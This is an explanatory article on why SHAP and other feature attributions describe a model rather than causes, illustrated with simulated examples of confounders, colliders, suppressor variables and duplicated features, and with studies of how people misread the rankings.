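# Feature attributions and causes: confounding, redundant features and group scores

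## What a feature attribution measures and what a causal claim adds

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a model's prediction or to the model's accuracy. Data scientists compute these numbers because many models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated to interpret directly. The most popular method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Users typically sort the inputs by attribution and look at those at the top.

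That list describes a model. People often also want to know what to change in the world to get a better outcome, and for that they need to know what causes the outcome.

McKinsey's *How to improve student educational outcomes* analysed the 2015 round of PISA, an international test and survey that covered more than half a million students in 72 countries. It picked the 100 most predictive variables out of more than 1,000 and sorted them into categories. Student "mindsets", such as knowing what motivated behaviour looks like, were twice as predictive of test scores as home environment and demographics. It then said that finding out how to shift mindsets "should be a priority globally". Bloom's press article, *Pupil motivation has more impact on success than socioeconomic status, McKinsey finds*, also treated the result as causal, telling teachers that mindsets have more influence on attainment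 than background does. The European volume, McKinsey's *Drivers of Student Performance*, does caution that the research is not a road map to improving school systems. The predictive result supports a programme to change mindsets only if motivation raises scores. Good scores may instead make students feel motivated, or a supportive home may produce both.

We don't know the true causes of PISA scores well enough to check that ranking, but in a simulation the researcher knows the causes. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) specified a small set of causes for kidney disease, generated data for 20,000 hospital patients, and trained a tree ensemble to predict the disease from four inputs: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. On 100,000 new simulated patients, the model was well calibrated and scored 0.80 on a standard measure of discrimination,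 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Insulin prescription ranked first by SHAP.

In the simulation, insulin has no effect on kidney disease. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but the data has no column for diabetes. A hospital that stopped prescribing insulin because of the ranking would prevent no kidney disease and would probably harm its diabetic patients.

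Specialists already know this. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, describes the step from ranking to advice as a temptation. Clinical papers now carry similar warnings, but the warnings don't always change how the rankings are used. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a study of dementia risk, states that its SHAP scores are not causal. It then matches modifiable features from the ranking, such as walking speed, to existing treatment guidelines, so a predictive ranking still helps determine what patients get advice about.

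### How Shapley attributions work

A *model* here is a function f that takes the values of n *features* (the input columns of a table, such as age or blood pressure) and returns a prediction of an outcome Y. An *attribution* φ_i is the score of feature i, and a *ranking* lists the features in order of their scores. Each SHAP score applies to a single prediction, so to rank features for a whole model, analysts usually average each feature's absolute scores over many rows.

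The mathematics comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its players when the players contribute unequally and their contributions overlap. In a model the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the prediction one would expect from knowing only the features in a set S. Then

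φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i.

The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight. Imagine revealing the features of one patient one at a time, in random order: the weight is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i. So φ_i is the average change in the expected prediction at the moment when feature i comes in. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

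φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

The scores of all features add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. Shapley's division is the only one that has this property, gives equal shares to equal contributors, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

The formula leaves v open, and most of the trouble starts there. A trained model needs a value in every input slot, so one can't simply run it on half a patient. Something has to go in the empty slots. The two common choices are:

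- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Keep the known values x_S, fill in the absent features from their overall distribution, and average the predictions.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Fill in the absent features from their distribution among cases that share the known values.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference between the conditional and marginal versions with a small table. The conditional version averages the model's predictions over only the rows that match the known value. The marginal version averages them over every row, after overwriting the known column with the known value. The two agree when features are independent. When features are correlated, overwriting can create people who don't exist, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, and the model has to make predictions about them. The conditional version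 avoids this, but the analyst has to estimate how every subset of features depends on every other, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature.

You can't tell from the label "SHAP" which version someone has used. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, compared the definitions of several methods with what their algorithms compute. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, fills in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones, which gives the marginal version. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", although computing it involves no intervention in the real world.

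Permutation importance, a common alternative to Shapley values, scores a feature by how much accuracy a fitted model loses when that feature's values are shuffled across the rows. It measures how much the model relies on the feature over a whole dataset, whereas a Shapley attribution usually concerns one prediction.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal claim needs a different vocabulary. A *causal graph* has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph of Carriero and colleagues has seven nodes:

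- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease
- age → hospitalisation ← kidney disease
- insulin prescription ← diabetes → kidney disease

Hypertension is a *mediator*, a variable that carries the effect of one variable (smoking) to another (kidney disease). Diabetes is a *confounder*, because it affects both a feature and the outcome. Insulin prescription is a *proxy*, because it predicts kidney disease only by being associated with diabetes. Hospitalisation is a *collider*, a variable that two others affect. A collider introduces no bias unless an analyst holds it fixed, for example by studying only hospital patients, which changes the association between its causes. In the simulation, older people get more kidney disease, but the model learned the reverse among the hospital patients. This is because younger patients are more likely to be in hospital for their kidneys,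 while older patients are there for many different reasons.

Causal researchers use the *do-operator*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to express what would happen if somebody changed a variable. The expression do(X = x) means setting X to the value x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes this as deleting every arrow into X in the graph and leaving the rest unchanged. The *causal effect* of X on Y is the change in Y when X is set to different values in this way.

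Observing who takes insulin and setting who takes it can give very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients have diabetes, that all of them and nobody else take insulin, and that kidney disease affects 30% of diabetics and 5% of everyone else. The disease rate is then 30% among patients who take insulin and 5% among those who don't, an association of 25 percentage points. If we instead gave insulin to everybody or to nobody, we would remove the arrow from diabetes to insulin but leave the arrow from diabetes to kidney disease. The disease rate would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% either way, so the effect of insulin is zero.

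The do-operator also supplies a third way to fill in the absent features:

- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Set the known features from outside, let the absent features respond as the causal graph dictates, and average the predictions.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a version of Shapley values in which the known features are set by intervention. Setting a known feature changes the distribution of an absent feature if the known one causes it, but not if the two are correlated only through a common cause. The formula for φ_i is unchanged.

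### Three targets

Someone who asks which features matter may mean at least three different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes these meanings by what it would take under each for a feature not to matter at all.

A feature attribution can measure **the effect of an input on the model's output**. A feature has no effect in this sense if one could rewrite the model f without it and get the same prediction for every possible input. Whether that is possible depends only on the model. Marginal Shapley values are meant to measure this effect, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends them by arguing that a model's inputs cause its output regardless of how the real features relate to one another.

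Another is **the association of a feature with the outcome** in the data. A feature can be associated with Y on its own or only once the other features are known, and these two associations can differ. For example, if Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps predict Y, but once one coin is known, the other determines Y.

The third is **the effect of a feature on the outcome in the world**. A feature has no effect in this sense if intervening to set it to any value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) scores this effect as the average outcome with the feature set one standard deviation above its mean, minus the average outcome with it set one standard deviation below.

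The kidney simulation has a feature for nearly every kind of disagreement between the three:

| Feature | SHAP score in the model | Association with kidney disease among hospital patients | Effect on kidney disease in the simulated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | Largest | Positive | None |
| Hypertension | Well above smoking | Positive | Raises risk |
| Smoking | Smallest | Positive, but adds little once hypertension is known | Raises risk, through hypertension |
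| Age | Negative | Negative | Raises risk |

A better model wouldn't fix the mismatch between attributions and causal effects. A feature may be associated with the outcome because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, or because something else causes both. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model can use all three equally well for prediction, and that training gives it no way to tell them apart. Flaxman and colleagues demonstrated the consequences by building toy datasets with known causes and scoring the features with TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models. A feature caused by the outcome scored high, though changing it would not affect the outcome. Changing a feature at the start of a causal chain would affect the outcome a lot, but that feature scored low because the model got the same information from the next feature in the chain.

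What an attribution measures sometimes matches the causal effect. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no effect on it, provided the feature was assigned at random and every value of interest had some chance of being assigned. Drug trials work because they assign treatments at random. Most published rankings come from observational records, where features were not assigned this way. There, the agreement depends on how complex the causal relationships are. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* reports that, on simulated data about exposures over a lifetime, SHAP explanations matched the true causal pathways when those were simple and diverged from them as the relationships became more complex.

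The causal value function doesn't by itself measure the third target, because it takes the expectation of f, the model's prediction, while the third target concerns Y. In the kidney model, the prediction rises when the insulin input goes from no to yes. Setting insulin from outside therefore changes the prediction, and a causal Shapley value gives insulin credit for that, even though no patient's kidneys are any different. "Causal" here refers to how the features affect one another on the way to the prediction. If a confounder is missing, the real outcome may not change with the prediction.

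### One model and one dataset under different causal graphs

A small example illustrates all three value functions. Janzing and colleagues used the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which returns its first input and does not use the second. Suppose both features are standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and consider the input x1 = x2 = 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide between the features.

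Three of the four values of v are the same under every method. When neither feature is known, the expected prediction is the average, so v(∅) = 0. Knowing x1 fixes the prediction, so v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1. The methods can differ only in v({2}), the expected prediction when only x2 is known.

Under the marginal version, X1 comes from its overall distribution, whose mean is 0, so v({2}) = 0. Then

φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1 and φ_2 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.

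Under the conditional version, x2 = 1 is informative. For standard normal variables the expected value of X1 given x2 is the correlation times x2, so v({2}) = 0.8. Then

φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ_2 = ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4.

The second feature gets 40% of the credit in a model that doesn't use it. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing because, as Rozenfeld explains, the rule applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under the conditional version, learning x2 changes the expected prediction. In this case, a correlation of ρ gives the second feature ρ/2 of the credit, so the split approaches half and half as the features become copies of each other.

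For the causal version, the correlation isn't enough. One has to know where it came from. Here are three ways to generate the features, with ε, ε1 and ε2 as independent standard normal noise:

- X2 causes X1: X1 = 0.8 X2 + 0.6 ε
- X1 causes X2: X2 = 0.8 X1 + 0.6 ε
- A hidden variable Z, also standard normal, causes both: X1 = √0.8 Z + √0.2 ε1 and X2 = √0.8 Z + √0.2 ε2

All three produce the same joint distribution of X1 and X2. But setting X2 to 1 from outside moves the average of X1 to 0.8 only in the first case. In the other two, X2 doesn't affect X1, so the average of X1 stays at 0.

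| How absent features get their values | v({2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, X2 causes X1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, X1 causes X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, hidden common cause | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Heskes and colleagues work through the same situation with the labels swapped, using examples that make the numbers easier to believe. If a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature (X1) and makes no direct use of season (X2), it seems fair to give season part of the credit, because season drives temperature. If the model instead predicts hotel bookings from season (X1), and temperature is X2, temperature should get none, because changing the temperature doesn't change the season. In the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, the causal relationship is itself uncertain. In a model that uses only apnoea, obesity gets no credit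 if a genetic predisposition causes both conditions, but it gets a share if each makes the other worse, as doctors more commonly assume.

More data wouldn't help in this example, because all three mechanisms produce the same distribution. This is partly because the variables are normally distributed. Flaxman and colleagues point out that with linear effects, independent non-normal noise and no hidden causes, the direction of an arrow can be detectable from the data. But those conditions are also assumptions about causes. With the model and the data both fixed, the second feature's causal attribution is 0.4 or 0 depending on which arrows the analyst draws.

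## How confounders, colliders and duplicate features change a ranking

### A subscription business with known causes

Dillon and colleagues simulated a subscription business to find out which parts of a SHAP ranking a company could safely act on. Their code generates 10,000 customers and records eight features of each: the discount offered at renewal, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the company, and the state of the regional economy. The data omits two other variables that influence the customers, which are how much a customer feels they need the product (product need) and how many bugs they actually ran into, reported or not. The team then trained a model with XGBoost, a popular method for building tree ensembles, to predict who would renew.

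Discount, ad spend and bugs reported ranked highest by SHAP. Only discount affects renewal, and the model got the direction of its effect wrong. We know this because the data were simulated, so each feature's effect could be measured by fixing the feature at a chosen value, rerunning the simulation and counting the renewals.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
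| Discount | Fewer renewals | Slightly more renewals |
| Ad spend | More renewals | None |
| Bugs reported | More renewals | None |
| Economy | More renewals | More renewals, by a similar amount |
| Sales calls | More renewals | More renewals, by a larger amount than SHAP suggests |

Product need is a hidden confounder because it affects both the discount and renewal. Salespeople offer big discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and uninterested customers tend to leave. In the published code, a customer with a product need of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, and one with a need of +1 gets 19%. Those 12 extra points of discount add about 0.006 to the score that determines renewal, while the lower need directly subtracts 0.36, about sixty times as much. If a model has a column for discounts but none for need, the association it learns between discounts and renewal mostly reflects the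 effect of need.

Product need also distorts the score for bugs reported. People who need a product more use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. They are also more likely to renew, so the score links reported bugs to higher renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal only slightly less likely, so it would take 72 extra bugs to offset one unit of product need.

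Ad spend gets a misleading attribution even though its confounders are in the data. The company advertises to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, who renew more often anyway. The model could have used those two columns and ignored ad spend, but ad spend combines them in one column. In the code, it equals 90 to 99% of monthly usage (a number between 0 and 1), plus 1 if the last upgrade was less than two time units ago, plus another 1 if it was less than one. A decision tree that splits customers at an ad spend of 1 therefore separates recent upgrades from the rest, and the remaining variation on each side is largely usage. XGBoost tends to produce simple models that predict well, so it relied on ad spend.

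Crediting ad spend with a false effect may be the most dangerous of the three mistakes, because nobody would find it odd that advertising works. Adjusting for the measured confounders with double machine learning removes this false effect, but it still gets the discount's effect wrong because product need wasn't measured.

The economy score is right because the economy varies independently of everything else that matters. No other column can receive credit for its effect, and no hidden variable affects both the economy and renewal. An analyst can check the first condition in the data but needs some knowledge of the business to check the second.

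Sales calls and interactions are near duplicates, because the number of interactions is the number of sales calls plus a small random extra that is zero for 82% of customers. Calls raise renewal directly, and also indirectly through interactions and by making customers feel they need the product. When the model had both columns, it assigned most of the effect of calls to interactions, and SHAP understated the effect of calls. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the SHAP scores came closer to the true effect.

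Splitting credit between duplicate features can reorder a ranking even if every feature is a real cause. Suppose one cause should get 10 points and another 7. If the first cause appears in two columns and the model uses them equally, each column gets 5 points and the weaker cause ranks first.

Dropping a column helped here because interactions are a consequence of calls. Dropping monthly usage would make the score for ad spend worse, because it would remove a confounder that the model could otherwise use. Both cases appear in the data as two correlated columns, so telling the cases apart requires the causal graph.

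### A collider among the inputs

Measuring product need would have fixed much of the problem with the retention model. But in an example from Martin and Haufe, an irrelevant feature gets a misleading score even though nothing is missing from the data and the model is the best possible one.

A patient is due for a blood glucose test for diabetes and eats breakfast beforehand, against the doctor's instructions. The reading follows

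G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25), Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Knowing only what somebody ate tells you nothing about whether they are diabetic.

Now suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, we would expect a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. The actual reading is 3 away from one and 37 away from the other, so the patient almost certainly has diabetes. If the patient ate 100 units, we would expect 125 without diabetes, and breakfast explains the reading well enough by itself. At 60 units the reading falls about midway between the two expectations, and the probability stays fairly close to the 15% we started with. Bayes'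 rule gives the exact figures:

odds of diabetes = (0.15 / 0.85) × exp[ 0.4 × (G − 0.4 C − 105) ]

A doctor who knows the reading but not the breakfast would put the probability at 17.7%. That is all we need to compute the Shapley values, taking v(S) to be the probability of diabetes given the features in S. For carbohydrates,

φ_C = ½ [ P(Y=1 | C) − P(Y=1) ] + ½ [ P(Y=1 | C, G) − P(Y=1 | G) ]

The first bracket is zero because breakfast and diabetes are independent. For the patient who ate 100 units, the second bracket is 0.0004 − 0.177, so φ_C is about −0.09.

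| Carbohydrates | Expected reading without / with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 130 | φ for carbohydrates | φ for glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 / 133 | 99.4% | +0.41 | +0.44 |
| 60 | 109 / 149 | 20.8% | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 125 / 165 | 0.04% | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The score for carbohydrates fell as the patient ate more. Anyone who interpreted the scores as causal effects would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

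The negative credit arises because glucose is a collider: diabetes and breakfast both have arrows into it. The second bracket measures what breakfast adds once the glucose reading is known, which holds the collider fixed. In the kidney simulation, the collider biased the results through the choice of patients, but here it is one of the model's inputs, so a more representative sample wouldn't help.

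The model should use breakfast as a feature, because without it the doctor would give all three patients the same estimate of 17.7% and be badly wrong about two of them. But it is a mistake to treat a feature's usefulness for interpreting a blood test as its effect on the disease.

Colliders can also reverse the sign of a causal feature's score. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises from 12% at a body mass index (BMI) of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. Their model also received a glucose reading and a measure of average blood sugar, both of which depend on BMI as well as on diabetes. High BMI then got negative Shapley values, because a high BMI is an alternative explanation to diabetes for a given blood sugar level. The values became positive under cc-Shapley, their variant that sets the other features by intervention.

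They found something similar with proteins whose causal graph biologists had already worked out. On its own, a higher level of the protein PKC goes with a slightly higher level of another protein, PKA. When the calculation included other proteins, PKC's scores for predicting PKA became mixed or even negative. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because they assumed the graph was correct and computed the scores on data drawn from a model fitted to it.

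### Suppressor variables

Breakfast is an example of a *suppressor*, a feature that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Psychologists and statisticians have discussed such variables since the 1940s. The smallest example has two features, x1 = y + d and x2 = d, where y is the outcome and d is unrelated noise. By itself, x2 is useless for predicting y. But x1 − x2 = y, so the best model gives the two features weights of equal size and opposite sign.

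*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs by sex. A model that takes sex into account will diagnose the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees sex ranked high may then conclude that it affects the risk.

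In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised this problem for brain imaging, where researchers often interpreted the weights of linear models directly. A brain region could get a large weight because its signal helped remove noise from a signal elsewhere. They proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which they called an activation pattern. In the small example, x2 correctly scores zero because d has no covariance with the model's output, y.

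Wilming, Budding and colleagues then tested newer methods. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The class changed pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, changed pixels in the upper left and upper right. A linear model could therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left, although no pixel in the right half carried any information about the class.

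With a strong enough signal, the models classified almost perfectly, but some explanations did much worse. The explanations were scored on how well they ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones, with 0.5 again meaning guessing. Permutation importance and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction) levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns and a few related methods came close to 1. Permutation importance even scored the upper right corner well above the lower left, where the signal was free of distraction.

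The problem remains even when the scores are calculated exactly, without approximations or small samples. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-feature problem in which only x1 is related to the class and the noise in the two features has correlation c. If s1 and s2 are the sizes of the noise in x1 and x2, the best classifier's weight on the suppressor, x2, is −c × s1/s2 times its weight on x1. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in x1 as in x2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as x1's, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would keep the suppressor and drop x1.

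Marginal and conditional Shapley values give the suppressor credit whenever c isn't zero, and so do permutation importance, LIME and integrated gradients (which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input). Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would flip a decision, also change the suppressor. Activation patterns give it exactly zero. So does a version of Shapley values that divides up explained variance instead of the prediction, although Martin and Haufe point out that this Shapley result holds only for that example and under a particular approximation.

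Linear problems are a narrow test for methods that people mostly apply to neural networks, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built harder ones in *XAI-TRIS*. They hid Tetris-like shapes in 64-by-64-pixel images, with 40,000 images per problem, and evaluated 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model. In one of the four problems the shapes moved and rotated, and in another the class depended on the combination of two shapes. The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a network can use the pixels beside a shape to remove noise from the pixels that form it. The pixels beside the shape then act as suppressors.

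The smoothed background made the explanations worse in most cases. In the two problems just described, a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model, located the shapes against the smoothed background better than nearly all of the attribution methods. Models with similar accuracy could also have very different explanations.

Two papers from 2025 extend the activation pattern to more flexible models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature and are reputed to be easy to interpret, also give false credit to suppressors. It generalises the pattern to correct this. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) starts from a local linear explanation such as LIME or KernelSHAP and converts its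 weights in a similar way. On the XAI-TRIS images, this method gave less false credit than the alternatives.

Haufe co-authored all these benchmarks, and in each of them a feature may count as important only if it is associated with the outcome. x2's score is arguably reasonable if the goal is to explain what drives the model's output, because x2 does drive it, but it doesn't help anyone looking for causes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that the first step in finding a confounder is to separate the features that are associated with the outcome from those that aren't. A method that credits suppressors fails to separate them.

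Attribution methods for images may also respond to whatever stands out. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used attribution maps to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. *Feature salience* tests whether such a map is good evidence of a confounder. It uses three training sets made from 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

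Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their discrimination score fell from 0.92 on similar photos to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats. If attributions track what a model has learned, they should give the watermarked area far more importance for those networks than for the others, but the difference was small. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test photo explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Attributions highlighted the watermark even for networks trained only on photos without one.

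So a bright watermark on an attribution map is weak evidence that the model uses the watermark, and the fall from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence. The experiment used images, and a table of customers has no edges or bright patches, so the result may not apply to rankings like the one for subscribers.

### How often people misread attributions

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether business researchers account for these effects when they draw conclusions from SHAP rankings. The team searched two publication databases and a preprint server, found more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, and picked out 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. In each paper, they first looked for signs that the researchers understood that the scores describe the model. Where they found none, they collected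 sentences that treated the scores as facts about the data.

By their count, 42% of the papers clearly drew conclusions about the data from the scores, and another 15% were ambiguous. Their figures imply that the share clearly doing so was similar in top journals, at about 44%.

These percentages depend on how the reviewers interpreted other people's wording. Ragodos and colleagues counted any claim about how the outcome varies with a feature, even if it was purely descriptive. But many of the sentences they collected go beyond description, for example by claiming that raising the top features would raise the outcome, or by advising policy makers on which factors to work on. The share of papers that make a strictly causal mistake is probably below 42%, though it's hard to say by how much.

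The same team simulated loan applications with a known approval rule and found that SHAP often got even the direction of an effect wrong. This is partly due to how Shapley values are defined, so it can happen without confounding. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative score for income, even though a higher income helps every applicant. Reading a negative score as "this feature lowers the outcome" will be wrong for roughly half of the applicants, even with a perfect model and exact scores. Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing each score by the applicant's difference from the average, which improves the match with the true effects but doesn't make the match reliable.

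Lay readers also draw causal conclusions from explanations of a model's predictions. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Some of these also received an explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The factors ranged from plausible causes of a higher salary, like an advanced degree, to probable consequences of being rich, like renting a penthouse.

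People who received the explanations were more inclined to treat the factors as real causes and to recommend that Tom act on them. In the second experiment, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations, which aren't necessarily causal, weakened the effect.

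## The view that an attribution should explain the trained model

In the kidney simulation, insulin prescription ranked first although insulin has no effect on the disease. On one view, that score is correct because an attribution should report how the model's output depends on its inputs. The model is a function whose inputs can be set to any values, and its prediction rises when the insulin entry changes from no to yes. On this view, confounding is a mistake by the reader, who interprets a fact about the model as a fact about kidneys.

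The view makes most sense when the model itself is under suspicion. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company that screens job applicants with a model. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights correlate with each other and with who gets hired. A court might accept selection by lifting ability as a business necessity, so it matters which of the two the model uses. An experiment on the model can show this, though the correlations can't. The analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random one, leaves the other entries alone, and finds that the model approves as many women as before. Doing the same with lifting ability raises the number of women approved, so the model selects by lifting ability.

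They also trained models on real survey data to predict who had been arrested, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression, removing gender barely changed the correlation between gender and the model's output (0.265 before, 0.253 after), because other inputs carry information about gender. Gender's influence, which they measured by randomising the gender entry, fell from 0.135 to exactly zero.

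### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues apply the same idea to Shapley values. Their argument has four steps:

1. Separate each real feature from the corresponding input. A patient's blood pressure is a property of the patient. The number in the model's blood pressure slot is a copy of it, and one can overwrite the copy without touching the patient.
2. Draw the causal graph. Each real feature has an arrow to its copy, and each copy has an arrow to the model's output. The real features may affect one another in any way, but the copies don't, because typing a number into one slot leaves the other slots as they were.
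3. Set the inputs in S to the values x_S. This cuts the arrows into those inputs. The remaining inputs still copy the real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution.
4. Average the output. The result is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which is the marginal value function.

The only causal assumption in this view is that a model's inputs cause its output, which is hard to dispute. Overwriting the season column does not change the temperature column. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues use the same do-operator on a different graph, where the interventions are on the real features and setting the season also changes the temperature.

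A feature the model doesn't use gets a marginal score of zero. If f doesn't use input i, adding i to a set S never changes v(S), so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero, however strongly feature i correlates with the others. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality that used waist circumference but not body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index was zero, while the conditional score gave it credit. A developer who wants to know whether a faulty column is affecting predictions needs the marginal score.

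An attribution of zero for gender is not enough for an audit, because a model can discriminate through proxies. Datta and colleagues therefore also measured how much each input affects the gap in outcomes between groups. In a model that predicted income, marital status had more influence on the gap between men and women than sex did.

### Predictions for people who don't exist

Marginal values can depend on predictions for impossible people, like the child with a driving licence mentioned earlier. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives another example. If a model has inputs for gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The model returns predictions for them, but no training data constrained those predictions.

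Here is how much that can matter, with invented numbers. Suppose a dataset contains 50% men, 40% women who aren't pregnant and 10% pregnant women, and a model predicts a risk of anaemia of 5%, 10% and 40% for the three groups. Let c be its prediction for a pregnant man. For a pregnant woman, the marginal values in percentage points are

- v(∅) = 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 10.5
- v({sex}) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13
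- v({pregnancy}) = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × c = 20 + 0.5c
- v({sex, pregnancy}) = 40

which gives φ_sex = 11.25 − 0.25c and φ_pregnancy = 18.25 + 0.25c. Three ordinary models agree on everybody in the dataset but differ on c:

| Model | c | φ for sex | φ for pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that splits on sex first | 5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Sum of a sex effect and a pregnancy effect | 35 | 2.5 | 27 |
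| Decision tree that splits on pregnancy first | 40 | 1.25 | 28.25 |

Her sex gets eight times as much credit under one tree as under the other, although both trees make the same prediction for every patient who could actually exist. If c were 80, being a woman would count as lowering her risk.

Combinations of feature values that are merely rare, rather than impossible, also distort importance scores. Hooker and Mentch generated an outcome from ten features. The first five had equal effects, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three with equal effects, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. With linear models, the order was correct.

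They explain the result for forests with a smaller simulation in which only x1 affects the outcome, but x2 is correlated with it. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training points that fall into the same box as the query. There are hardly any training points where x1 is high and x2 is low, so a box covering that corner has to extend beyond it to include some. In some trees the box includes points where both features are high, and in others it includes points where both are low. The forest's prediction in that corner therefore depends on x2. Shuffling x2 moves many queries into such corners, which makes x2 look important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

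Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that SHAP has the same weakness. The available remedies have drawbacks for anyone who thinks an attribution should explain the trained model. Hooker and Mentch suggest retraining the model after shuffling a feature. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation and quite unimportant after retraining. But retraining measures how well other features can replace temperature, not how much the original model relied on it.

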